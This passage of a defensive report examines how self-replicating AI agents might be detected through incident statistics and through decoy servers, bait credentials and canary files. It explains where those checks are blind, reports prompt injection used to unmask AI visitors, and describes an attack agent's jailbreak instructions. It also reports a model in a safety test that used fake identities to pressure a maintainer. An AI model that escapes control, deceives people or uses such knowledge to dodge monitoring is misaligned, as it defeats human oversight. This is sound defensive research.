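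Most analysts use Kendall's τ to check whether that series rises. They compare every pair of time points, count the pairs in which the later value is higher, subtract the number in which it is lower, and divide by the total number of pairs. A τ of 1 means the statistic always rose, and −1 means it always fell. They then compare τ with the values they would get from a population that is not approaching a transition.

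Choices in this procedure can reverse the result. In their review, Southall and colleagues applied it to monthly whooping cough cases in American states from 1992 to 2007. In Vermont, the variance rose strongly when the window covered 15% to 55% of the series, but fell strongly with longer windows. In Mississippi, τ for the variance was at least 0.75 when they subtracted the average across states, but only about 0.25 when they subtracted a smoothed version of the state's own cases. They concluded that the analysis could not establish the status of whooping cough in Mississippi.

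The interval between counts also affects whether these warning signs appear. Replicators that copy themselves within hours might recover from a disturbance within days. If their recovery rate fell from 1.0 to 0.1 a day, the autocorrelation of daily counts would rise from 0.37 to 0.90. Monthly incident counts would barely show the change, because their autocorrelation would rise only from zero to 0.05.

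The most important choice for defenders is the comparison population. Many studies use one in a steady state, which tests whether a statistic can distinguish an approaching transition from no change. A harder test uses a population whose counts are changing for some other reason, such as a count that falls because agents have become quieter. According to the review, statistics with excellent scores on the easier test can perform poorly on the harder one.

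Brett and Rohani's method, one of the more promising in the review, combines several statistics into one measure. It flagged every state where whooping cough re-emerged, but also 30% to 50% of the states where it did not. The likelihood ratio of an alarm was therefore between 2 and 3.3. Such an alarm would raise odds of 1:10 to between 1:5 and 1:3, which might justify a closer look but would not be conclusive.

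### What changes when only reported events are visible

The theory describes the number of copies running at a given moment, which corresponds to the prevalence of a disease. Incident reports record events over a period, which correspond to new cases. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020) compared the two kinds of data in *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*. They ran 500 simulations of a disease among 10,000 people. In each, they steadily reduced transmission over 500 days, so that the number of people each patient would infect in a fully susceptible population fell from 5 to 0. As the disease neared elimination, the variance of prevalence rose, as the theory predicts, but the variance of new cases fell.

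New cases behave differently because they approximately follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at some underlying rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so both fall before a disease disappears and rise before one emerges. An analyst who expected the variance of incident reports to rise before a collapse would therefore misread a real collapse as a sign that the replicators were doing well.

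One statistic, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), rose before elimination in both kinds of data and distinguished declining diseases from stable ones almost perfectly. Defenders should be careful with this result because the coefficient for a Poisson count is one over the square root of the mean, so it rises whenever the mean falls, whatever the cause. A fall in the mean from 100 to 20 raises it from 0.10 to 0.22. The simulations compared declining diseases only with ones in a steady state, not with a disease whose cases had merely become harder to see. Southall and colleagues also assumed perfect reporting.

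Imperfect reporting changes the variance in a second way. Let *X* be the number of visible acts in a month and ρ the reporting rate (*r* in the earlier count model), and suppose that people report each act independently. For a given *X*, the count *C* has a mean of ρ*X* and a variance of ρ(1−ρ)*X*. Adding the variation in *X* itself gives the thinning formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \rho^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \rho(1-\rho)\,E(X)$$

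The first term carries information about the population. The second is noise from which acts people happen to report, and it dominates when ρ is small.

The formula follows from the reporting model of O’Dea and Drake (2018), in *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission*, who looked for statistics that do not change with the reporting rate. They found one in the normalised second factorial moment:

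$$\frac{E[C(C-1)]}{E(C)^2}$$

The numerator counts pairs of reports. Both acts in a pair get reported with probability ρ², and dividing by the squared mean cancels this factor. The invented examples below all average 100 visible acts a month.

| Situation | Reporting rate | Mean count | Variance of count | Pair ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of acts is 200 | 0.2 | 20 | 24 | 1.01 |
| Variance of acts rises to 2,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 96 | 1.19 |
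| Variance of acts is 200 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.04 | 1.01 |
| Variance of acts rises to 2,000 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.76 | 1.19 |
| Variance stays at 200, reporting improves | 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 1.01 |
| Variance stays at 200, reporting swings | 0.1 or 0.3 | 20 | 125 | 1.26 |

If the variance of visible acts rises tenfold, the count's variance rises fourfold when people report a fifth of the acts, but only 35% when they report a fiftieth. Better reporting can also produce the same signs as slowing down. When the reporting rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the count's variance triples although the population has not changed. If the visible acts of successive months have a correlation of 0.6, the autocorrelation of the counts also doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4.

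The pair ratio in the last column is unaffected by the improvement in reporting, as O'Dea and Drake intended. It would also stay the same if all agents became quieter to the same degree, since dropping a random half of visible acts has the same effect on the count as reporting half of them. In one of their simulations, transmission rose over ten years while the reporting rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1. The true number of cases rose from 2 to 10 a week, but the average number of reports stayed at one a week. By their formula, the pair ratio should have risen from 1.43 to 1.87, which would have revealed the growth.

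A single series was far too noisy to show this, because estimates of the ratio varied about five times as much as the change they were supposed to reveal. Averaging over 1,000 series solved the problem, even when the series differed somewhat. A defender might get many series by counting incidents separately at each hosting company, but would struggle to find a thousand that respond to the same population in roughly the same way.

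The last row of the table shows a more basic weakness. If the reporting rate alternates between 0.1 and 0.3 as news coverage varies, the ratio rises to 1.26 even though the agents haven't changed. In the model with 10,000 vulnerable machines, a real approach to collapse would raise it only from about 1.00 to 1.01. The Loss of Control Observatory's counts halved and doubled during 2026, which suggests that public interest in misbehaving AI may vary this much.

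### Malaria, measles and honey bees

The best-known success on real data comes from two tea plantations in Kericho, Kenya. The plantations' hospital counted malaria cases every month from 1965, and the drug chloroquine kept transmission low until an outbreak in April 1993. That month had at least two and a half times as many cases as any earlier month. Harris, Hay and Drake (2020), in *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, calculated ten statistics in a 40-month rolling window over the eleven years before the outbreak. To judge whether a trend was unusual, they shuffled the months 10,000 times and repeated the calculation.

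Nine of the ten statistics rose, as the theory predicts for a returning disease. Five of them reached a p-value below 0.05 at some point in the last 96 months. The autocovariance (the autocorrelation before dividing by the variance) did so 15 months before the outbreak, and the variance did so 4 months before. Another statistic gave a warning about 65 months ahead that lasted only a few months.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Testing ten statistics over 96 months gives many chances for a low p-value, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a correction for this. Shuffling also removes the ordinary similarity between neighbouring months, so a series with that similarity may look unusual even if no outbreak is coming. The test covered only one outbreak and no comparable plantations without an outbreak, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

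Overlapping windows easily produce trends. The rolling mean in the same data rose almost without interruption for eleven years (τ = 1.000), yet about 16% of the shuffled series had a trend that strong. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their months, so the rolling mean drifts smoothly up or down for long stretches even when the data are random.

Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, avoided the problem of having only one outbreak by simulating many. They fitted models to weekly measles reports from four cities in Niger and ran each scenario 500 times per city. They then divided each simulation into a half far from the transition and a half close to it, and measured how well each statistic distinguished the two. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen value from the close half exceeds one from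 the far half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and values near 0 or 1 are both informative.

Before measles re-emerged, the mean, variance, autocorrelation and two related statistics all rose, often with an AUC near 1. They performed worse when the disease returned quickly, because there was less data. Before elimination, only the mean, variance and autocovariance were reliable, and all three fell. Autocorrelation, the statistic emphasized in the theory, was not a strong indicator of elimination, and results were worse in the smaller cities.

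The mean, variance and autocovariance were reliable indicators of elimination in these models, where the reporting rate was constant. But agents can also lower the mean count by becoming quieter, and the variance of a count largely follows its mean, so both can fall without elimination. The autocovariance also shrinks with the square of the reporting rate.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) analyzes temperature records from ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Temperature variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing hives, but they also rose in healthy ones. With daily temperatures, the AUC was 0.32 for the variance, 0.48 for the autocorrelation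 and 0.57 for the mean. With readings every 20 minutes, it was 0.53, 0.38 and 0.66, respectively.

With only five hives in each group, the AUC of a useless indicator would vary by chance around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.19. All six scores are within one standard deviation of 0.5, so the data cannot show that the variance is useless or that the mean works. Proverbio and colleagues also warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few colonies.

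Their simulations are more informative because they do not depend on the ten hives. In a standard model of a bee colony, slowing down precedes collapse, but one year of data produced no lasting, statistically significant signal at any sampling frequency. With very long series, signals became significant after about 1,600 days. In the real hives, random fluctuations were strongly correlated over time even far from collapse. Mite infestations can also worsen too quickly for the theory to apply, and temperature is an imperfect proxy for the number of bees.

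An incident count has similar problems because it is an indirect measure and public interest makes it persistent. The record is also short. By August 2026 the Observatory had been counting for about ten months, a quarter of one window in the Kericho analysis. If replicators reproduce much faster than malaria, daily counts could in principle cover enough generations, but only if people noticed the incidents and dated them to the day.

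### Collapses without warning

Longer series would not give warning of every kind of collapse. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) describe the familiar case, in which a system slows down before a sudden shift, and several cases in which it does not. A large external shock can destroy a population that was far from any tipping point, and a population can also switch to another state by chance. In some models the variance even falls before the population dies out. They also cite a study that found no slowing down before 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age.

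Shocks seem likely to matter for replicators. If a software company fixed the flaw that most copies use to spread, or a few large hosting companies closed the accounts that copies run on, a stable population could collapse within days. A collapse could therefore be real even if no critical slowing down preceded it.

Slowing down can also occur without a tipping point. Boettiger and colleagues describe a grazing model in which variance and autocorrelation rise and then fall as the prey population declines smoothly. They argue that analysts must establish what kind of transition a system can undergo before interpreting such signals. Nobody has done this for AI replicators. It would require at least a rough model of how copies spread and what limits their number.

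Interactions between lineages further complicate detection. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, grew two strains of yeast together, one that breaks down sugar for both and one that only consumes the result. They diluted the cultures daily, which had the effect of a death rate. As they increased the dilution towards the point of collapse, the productive strain became more numerous because its competitor declined first. Variation between replicate cultures rose sharply in both strains, but the autocorrelation of either strain alone did not increase significantly. If replicator lineages compete for the same machines, the one defenders observe might also be growing shortly before the whole population collapses.

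### Rescue by resistant variants

Evolutionary rescue is the recovery of a declining population through the spread of variants that resist whatever is killing the rest. The resistant variants must already exist or arise before the population dies out, and they must grow under the conditions that make the others decline. The earlier example with 900 noisy and 100 quiet agents was an evolutionary rescue.

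Among the tests described here, Kericho is the closest to a real case of rescue, because malaria returned there as chloroquine-resistant parasites spread. Harris and colleagues treat the growing share of resistant parasites as the slow change that pushed transmission over the threshold. Their result suggests that a rescue can produce warning signs in case counts, at least when resistance takes about a decade to spread and the reporting rate stays constant.

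In event counts, the direction of the variance should help distinguish a rescue from a collapse, because variance falls before elimination and rises before re-emergence. Southall and colleagues recommend watching it for this reason when a disease is close to elimination but might return. However, the signal can lag the recovery. In the example, reports keep falling for three months after the population starts to recover, and the variance of a Poisson count falls with them.

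The likelihood ratios in the table show how slowly evidence builds up. They compare the rescue with a collapse in which the 100 quiet agents never existed. Each ratio is for a count close to what the rescue would produce, and the last column adds five reports a month from unrelated causes.

| Month | Expected reports in a collapse | Expected reports in a rescue | Likelihood ratio | Ratio with unrelated reports |
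|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 87,000 | 10 |

In month 3, when the recovery begins, the count is almost no evidence for or against a rescue. By month 8, if replicators cause every report, the count is overwhelming evidence of a rescue, with a likelihood ratio of 87,000, because a true collapse would have brought the count almost to zero. Five unrelated reports a month reduce that ratio to 10. The population in month 8 is already larger than it was at the start.

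Critical slowing down would not give an earlier warning in this example. Each group's growth rate is constant and never close to zero, so neither group slows down. The growth rate of the whole population does pass through zero, but only because its composition changes.

Reports sorted by lineage would be more useful. The quiet agents should cause 0.4 reports in month 1, 1.1 in month 3 and 3.0 in month 6, so their count rises from the start while the total falls. Doctors test malaria parasites for drug resistance for the same reason. Any one month's count is too small for a confident conclusion, but combining reports from several months or several companies would help. To sort reports this way, investigators would need to recover enough of an agent's software to recognise its lineage, and a screenshot or a strange electricity bill would rarely provide that.

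### Signals from a change in behaviour

Agents can also produce the statistical signs of slowing down by changing how they act, while their number stays the same. Suppose that a population commits an average of 100 visible acts a month, independently of each other, and that people report a fifth of them. The count of reports has a mean and variance of 20. If the agents start acting in bursts of five but still commit 100 acts on average, the variance of the acts rises from 100 to 500, and the variance of the count rises from 20 to 36 while its mean stays at 20. An analyst could take the higher variance as a sign that the population is near a tipping point, when the cause might be a routine software update that makes the agents process tasks in batches.

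Autocorrelation can rise for similar reasons. If agents become more cautious after news of a crackdown and gradually resume their usual activity, months with few incidents will tend to cluster. This persistence comes from the agents' reaction to the news and can occur even if their population's return rate has not changed.

A general reduction in visible acts can instead hide a real warning signal. Like a lower reporting rate, it leaves fewer reported acts, so random variation in which acts people report masks the fluctuations in the population.

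A defender who sees the variance rise therefore needs to know how often bursts, news or better reporting would produce the same rise. Nobody has measured this for AI incidents. If these causes produce it about as often as a population near collapse does, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The pair ratio removes only the simplest of these alternatives, a uniform change in reporting or visibility. The cause of a spontaneous fluctuation remains uncertain, whereas a defender who deliberately disturbs the population and times its recovery at least knows when the disturbance happened and how large it was.

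## How decoys work and what contact with one proves

An incident enters a count only if somebody notices and reports it, whereas a decoy's owner automatically records every use of the decoy. Ordinary users also have no reason to touch it, so the owner doesn't have to find one suspicious action among thousands of innocent ones. But a careless developer, a criminal's script and a member of a self-sustaining population of AI agents can all trigger the same alert.

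To find replicators, defenders would put decoys next to things replicators need. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list computing capacity, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency and access to more systems. They call this use of decoys speculative, but think it could provide one of the few early warnings of agents that sustain themselves outside human control.

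### Decoy compute

Decoy compute is a fake machine or service that appears to offer processing power. It can look like a server with idle graphics processors and a weak password, where a replicator could run a copy of its weights. It can also look like a language model that answers requests from anyone. An agent that consists of a few text files and relies on an outside model could use it instead of a paid account.

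Decoys of this kind don't stand out, because many real servers are just as exposed. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports that the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own hardware. Ollama requires no password unless the server's owner sets one up.

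Any connection to the decoy can trigger an alert, but how much the owner learns depends on how much the decoy lets the visitor do. A simple decoy with only a login screen records the visitor's address, the time and the passwords tried. A more elaborate decoy runs a real operating system in isolation, so the owner can also see the visitor's commands and any software it uploads. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, prices range from a few thousand dollars for a ready-made simple decoy to tens of millions for a company-wide system.

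Cisco Talos, a security research group, demonstrated an inexpensive alternative in which ChatGPT simulates a Linux computer by generating a plausible reply to each command. A skilled person would soon notice, but the group expects automated attackers to be easier to fool. A simulated computer can't run a model, though, so the owner would never see whether a replicator could complete a working copy of itself. To see that, the owner would need a decoy with real processors and would have to keep the new copy from reaching other machines.

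### Bait credentials

A bait credential is a fake key or password that raises an alert when someone tries it. Defenders leave it where an intruder would look, such as in a configuration file or command history. A replicator might try a cloud key to rent machines in somebody else's name, or a key to a commercial model to bill its model use to another customer.

*Honeypots for AI Agents* compares two ways of raising the alert. The Canarytokens service creates a real user account at Amazon Web Services and monitors Amazon's activity log for any use of the account's key, so an alert takes some minutes. Snare, a newer tool, installs a hook on the machine where the key is stored, and the hook fires as soon as a program looks up the key. Unlike the hook, Amazon's log also shows when a thief uses a copy of the key on another machine.

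Snare's alerts identify the software that made the request and the network it came from. If that network belongs to a cloud provider, Snare labels the alert "Likely AI agent". The label is weak evidence of an AI agent, because criminals also run many ordinary scripts from cloud servers.

The use of a long random key proves more than a connection to a server does. Nobody could have guessed the key, so the visitor must have got it, directly or through someone else, from the place where the defender left it. If each location has its own key, the defender can also tell which location the key came from.

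### Canary resources

A canary resource is a file, account or service that sends an alert when someone opens, uses or changes it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that AI companies plant files that look like model weights, in case one of their models tries to copy itself out of the company. A fake cryptocurrency wallet could serve the same purpose outside the company, since a replicator might need money to rent machines.

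Inside a company, the alert can identify the account that opened the file and the program it used. Companies usually give their agents a defined set of tasks, so an agent that opens a canary file outside its tasks has at least exceeded its permissions. The alert alone does not show whether the agent acted on its own initiative, because an outsider had inserted instructions, or because an employee had reconfigured it.

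### Contacts that are not attacks

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect decoys inside an organisation's network to produce almost no false positives. But on the open internet, automated scanners contact every reachable machine, including decoys. Bodolay, in *Finding Signal in the Noise*, collected about 8 million log entries from 14,000 addresses over several months, much of it background noise from scanners.

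Few of the sources that reached a decoy tested between May and July 2026 went on to exploit it. The decoy imitated a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. According to a summary on the security site OffSeq, about 1,000 sources reached it, 596 used the protocol and 24 actively exploited the server. Those 24 ran 628 commands and searched the server's store of secrets 248 times. Someone later tried three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon account, in two cases to run language models.

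Some scanning comes from researchers, and experts disagree about which scans are theirs. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that decoys run by the company GreyNoise captured over 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, some of them from two large campaigns. One campaign used infrastructure made for security testing and tried to trick servers into contacting outside addresses. The other searched for exposed language models. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning for Your AI Deployments and Middleware* considers the first campaign more likely to be the work of attackers. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* argues that attackers were also behind the second, because its two addresses had previously exploited known software flaws. An address's history is useful evidence, but someone else may have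 taken over the address since.

False alarms also happen inside organisations. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that a developer on a shared machine may find a planted key and try to use it for real work. A legitimate coding agent may do the same, because it often runs with all of its user's permissions and reads whatever seems relevant to its task.

A legitimate agent can reach even a decoy on the public internet. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a fake language model that somebody else included in a service offering "free" models. A real coding agent connected to it and sent its session history, information about its user's files and a list of its tools. Any good test would have classified this visitor as an AI agent, but it was probably just doing its user's programming work.

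### Four claims that need different evidence

A defender who receives an alert might make any of four claims about it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Something touched the decoy | A reliable log, and a check that no backup program, virus scanner or employee caused the alert |
| It was an AI agent | Behaviour that ordinary programs and people rarely show, or a copy of the agent's instructions |
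| It acted without a human operator | Evidence of who started it, who can direct or stop it and who profits from it |
| It belongs to a replicating population | Working copies on several hijacked machines, and traces of which copy installed which |

Decoys are very good at detecting contact. Any further claim needs evidence about whatever made the contact, and a decoy can collect only part of that evidence.

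### Recognising an AI agent

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes an early attempt to pick AI agents out of ordinary attack traffic. Reworr and Volkov worked at Palisade Research, which later ran the replication experiment with containers. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses in various countries. The servers accepted logins over SSH, the standard method for controlling a machine remotely. To attract visitors, they used domain names that suggested government defence work and listed the servers on search engines that hackers use.

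The first stage of Reworr and Volkov's test used prompt injection, which means placing text where a language model will read it and may follow it as an instruction. *Hunting for AI Hackers* explains that a later request can override what the model read earlier. The researchers hid such requests in the servers' greeting, in files and in the output of common commands. To comply with one request, a visitor had to enter a command that included the name of the first American president, which a conventional attack program could not have worked out. The researchers classified a visitor that complied as a potential AI agent and then asked it to reveal its original instructions.

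The second stage measured how fast the visitor answered. In the team's trials, agents based on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. A visitor that passed both stages counted as a confirmed agent. The test needed both stages because most conventional bots also answered within 1.7 seconds, and a curious person can follow a planted instruction.

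In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and Reworr and Volkov found 8 possible AI agents among them. One visitor followed the planted instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds but did not reveal its own instructions. Another also complied but often took over 10 seconds between commands, and the researchers suspect it was human.

The volume of traffic makes these 8 detections hard to interpret. If one in a million ordinary attempts passed the first stage by accident, 8 million attempts would produce about 8 possible agents without any AI involved. Nobody has measured that error rate. The test can also miss real agents, since some ignore planted instructions and newer models may spend longer than 1.7 seconds reasoning before they answer.

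Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions in December 2025, with 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report the same agent counts for early 2026, when total interactions had passed 21 million. In the dashboard's list of origins, the 14 potential agents are 14 attempts from only seven addresses. Six of those attempts came from two almost identical addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

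The first 8 million attempts contained about one possible agent per million, and the next 13 million about one per two million. The rate fell even though security companies were reporting more and more attacks by AI agents. So few possible agents were detected that chance could explain part of the drop. Conventional bots may also have become more active, or newer agents may have been less likely to follow planted text. Reworr and Volkov warn that their servers saw only a small part of the internet's attack traffic, and that attackers of better-protected systems may behave differently.

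Other researchers try to identify AI agents by their pattern of actions. daily.dev's *Catching AI red teamers in the wild using reverse prompt injection* summarises a test with a fake website, which received 58 requests in 19 minutes through the anonymity network Tor. The visitor took fake credentials from hidden comments on the page, switched between several kinds of software and changed its strategy partway through. This looks like an AI agent, although a person with a few scripts could also have done each of these things.

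Even clear signs that AI was used in an attack may not show that an agent carried it out. Symantec's report *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes a September 2026 intrusion into a real company's web server. On the first day, the attackers' commands contained typing errors. The next day, they spent almost two hours submitting long, error-free scripts with labelled sections and comments that read like a model's reasoning. Symantec concluded that AI had probably written the scripts, but a person could still have pasted them in one at a time.

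*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques that exploit more specific weaknesses of language models, including their biases, their limited memory and the way they split text into tokens. Most of the techniques do not rely on prompt injection, so they may still work on models that have learned to ignore planted instructions. Some hide real assets, some expose an AI attacker with bait designed for language models, and others trap the attacker in a loop.

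With these techniques, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues protected all 11 of their practice targets, taken from hacking competitions. The targets are not a random sample of real systems, and even if they were, 11 successes out of 11 would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 24%. The result also measures only how well the techniques stop AI agents. To identify AI agents with the techniques, defenders would need to know how often people and conventional bots trigger the same bait.

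### Looking for the human operator

Symantec's honeypot, a fake AI server, captured the instructions of the attack agent Skynet, which nearly established what kind of software had contacted it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the honeypot logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for exposed models and configuration files, or attempts to use stolen keys.

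Skynet's instructions came with definitions of about 74 tools. Its operators mistook the decoy for a real model that would carry out the instructions. They had tried to disable a commercial model's safeguards by describing the theft of secrets as normal programming and casting the model as a fictional companion devoted to them.

These instructions are much stronger evidence of an AI agent than a fast reply, because conventional malware has no use for text that persuades a language model to cooperate. Strictly speaking, only the agent's harness reached the decoy, and it was looking for a model to direct it. The decoy did not execute any of the tools, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, so Symantec learned what the agent was supposed to do but not whether it could do it.

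The same text is evidence that the agent had human operators. They had set its goal and stood to earn the cryptocurrency, so it would have been working for them even though they left it to find its own targets and its 100,000 steps could have let it act for a long time without supervision.

*Proof Over Prediction*, by another security company, Zenity, also describes attackers who used hijacked services to run autonomous agents against other targets. It reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on Zenity's worldwide network of AI decoys. Infobae describes three operators Zenity detected between March and May. In a 140,000-character message, one set up an automated attack on a French auction site and told the model not to ask for permission.

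Some of the best evidence of unsupervised attacks came from the attackers' own equipment. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports Google's statement that it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time." Google relied on an exposed server that held data stolen from victims and a framework called exploit_agent. The framework compared web applications before and after security updates to look for the flaw, then wrote an attack and launched it. A comment in a configuration file labelled certain keys as being for automatic exploitation. It would have been hard to tell from a decoy that nobody had approved the attack it received. The comment also shows that the framework had an owner, even if nobody supervised each attack.

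Decoys can provide some evidence of whether a person is supervising an agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that an agent that pauses at important decisions may be waiting for a person to review its work. But an agent that never pauses may still have an owner who reads the results later. They consider it an unsolved problem to distinguish highly autonomous agents that are under human control from those that are not.

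A contact may also come from an agent in a safety test. SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* reports that an Anthropic model, during a test by UK AISI, created fake identities and used them to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. A researcher noticed and stopped the model. If the model had touched a decoy, the decoy's owner could have correctly concluded that an AI agent was pursuing a harmful plan of its own, but not that nobody could switch it off. After a suspicious contact, defenders should therefore ask the major AI developers and testing institutes whether one of their agents was responsible.

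### Evidence of a replicating population

Finding a self-copying program on decoy compute is not enough to identify an AI replicator, because conventional malware can behave in ways that an investigator might expect from one. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a program that attacked the company's fake language-model server. The program copied itself to another location on the machine, disguised itself as part of the operating system and scheduled a check every 15 minutes to restart it if it had stopped. It communicated through a network of peers, so defenders could not disable it by blocking one central server. But it had no language model and was designed to mine cryptocurrency.

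The software that contacted Symantec's decoy was at least an AI agent, and according to TechRadar, Symantec thought its design was "meant to sustain itself" because each break-in could pay for the next. That describes the operators' goal, and iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, relaying The Register, notes that the researchers had no evidence that the agent had been used in real large-scale attacks. Tens of thousands of addresses contacted the decoy, but many unrelated scanners look for exposed models, so the number of addresses isn't evidence of that many copies of the agent.

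To establish that a replicating population exists, investigators would have to trace a contact to the machine it came from, find a working copy there that the machine's owner hadn't installed, and identify the machine that had put it there. Several such links would show that copies produce further copies. Investigators would also need to estimate whether the copies spread fast enough to replace those that defenders remove.

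Bait credentials could help with this tracing. If an agent stole a unique key from one decoy and the key later turned up on several hijacked machines, those machines would probably be connected. They might not be running copies of the same agent, though, because criminals also trade in stolen access. Infobae mentions an underground market that resold access to more than 30 providers of AI models. Finding the key with the same harness and inherited notes on several machines would be much better evidence of a lineage.

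### How much one contact should change a defender's mind

The same contact can be strong evidence of an AI agent but weak evidence of a replicator population, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a decoy receives 30,000 sessions a month, of which one, on average, comes from an AI agent run by criminals. The defender uses a test that such an agent passes 30% of the time and any other visitor passes only once in 3 million sessions.

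One session passes the test. Before the test, the odds that the session came from an AI agent were about 1 to 30,000. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 divided by one in 3 million, or 900,000, which raises the odds to 30 to 1. The defender can therefore be about 97% sure that the visitor was an AI agent.

Whether a passing session indicates that a replicator population exists depends on how often each possible cause would produce such a session.

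| Cause | Expected passing sessions per month |
|---|---|
| Conventional bots and people | 0.01 |
| AI agents run by criminals | 0.30 |
| Replicators, if a population exists | 0.05 |

Without a replicator population, the defender should expect 0.31 passing sessions a month. With one, the figure is 0.36. If passing sessions occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the likelihood ratio for exactly one is

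$$LR = \frac{0.36\,e^{-0.36}}{0.31\,e^{-0.31}} \approx 1.10$$

A defender who put the probability that the population exists at 1% before the contact should now put it at 1.1%. Even a test for AI that conventional bots and people never passed would raise the ratio only to 1.11, because criminals' agents would still cause most of the passing sessions.

The more criminals use AI agents, the less such a contact reveals about replicators. If their agents caused only 0.01 passing sessions a month instead of 0.30, the ratio would be 3.3 and the probability would rise from 1% to about 3%. But criminals want stolen computing power for many of the same reasons a replicator would. *LLMjacking evolved* (Michael Clark, 2026) reports that attackers have used stolen computing power to build AI tools for further attacks. According to Help Net Security's account of Google's findings, the resulting charges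 sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day.

Evidence from the visitor's own machine would raise the probability of a replicator population much more. Suppose investigators trace the contact to a hijacked server, find a working copy of a model there and learn from the logs that another hijacked server installed it. They would find this after 50% of contacts from replicators and 0.2% of contacts from criminals' agents, since criminals occasionally use one hijacked server to set up the next. They would never find it after contacts from conventional bots or people. Together, the contact and this evidence have a likelihood ratio of about 41, which raises the probability from 1% to 29%.

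A second such contact and find in another month would raise it to about 94% if the two were independent. They would not be independent if one criminal group had set up all the servers, and the second find would then add much less.

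## What it proves when no decoy is touched

A defender who sets out decoys will usually find no replicator. Scanners touch decoys on the open internet all day, so "silence" here means that no contact has led investigators to a replicator. Silence is evidence that replicators are absent only to the extent that the decoys would probably have exposed a real population. The easiest case to assess is a population that doesn't know about the decoys and does nothing to avoid them.

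### Surveillance sensitivity and the probability of absence

Surveillance sensitivity, *S*, is the probability that a surveillance system detects a population of a stated minimum size if it is present. Suppose that such a population gives defenders *n* independent chances to detect it, and that each chance succeeds with probability *p*. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

$$S = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

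In an invented example, each copy has a 2% chance per month of touching a decoy and leading investigators to a replicator. With 115 copies, *S* for one month is 1 − 0.98¹¹⁵, or about 0.90.

The 2% must be the chance of completing every step from first contact to confirmed find. If it were only the chance of touching a decoy, the earlier example's rates of 30% for passing the defender's test and 50% for finding a working copy would reduce the chance of a confirmed find to 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.3%. The same 115 copies would then give a sensitivity of 0.29.

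Let π be the probability of absence before the search, the prior. If defenders follow up every contact until they have excluded false alarms, an absent population always produces silence, and a population of the minimum size produces it with probability 1 − *S*. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{no detection}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-S)}$$

With a prior of 0.5 and a sensitivity *S* of 0.90, the probability of absence rises to 0.91 when no decoy is touched. The likelihood ratio in favour of absence is 1/(1 − *S*), here 10 to 1.

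### How the assumptions change the answer

The prior matters a great deal unless the search is very sensitive.

| Prior probability of absence | *S* = 0.50 | *S* = 0.90 | *S* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

*Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a review of how pest controllers decide that a species is gone, illustrates this with two islands where a team has laid rat poison. The poison covers all of the first island but leaves large gaps on the second. Equally thorough searches then find no rats on either island. The first is still more likely to be free of rats, because the poison was more likely to have worked there.

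Past eradications of similar species can provide a prior probability of absence for rats. Defenders have no such record for replicators, so one reasonable person might start at 0.5 and another at 0.99. The second could report a 99% probability of absence without setting out any decoys. Readers therefore need to know the sensitivity of the search, as they do with the warning levels.

The minimum population size matters just as much. The next table uses the same 2% chance per copy and prior of 0.5, assuming the population stays constant over time.

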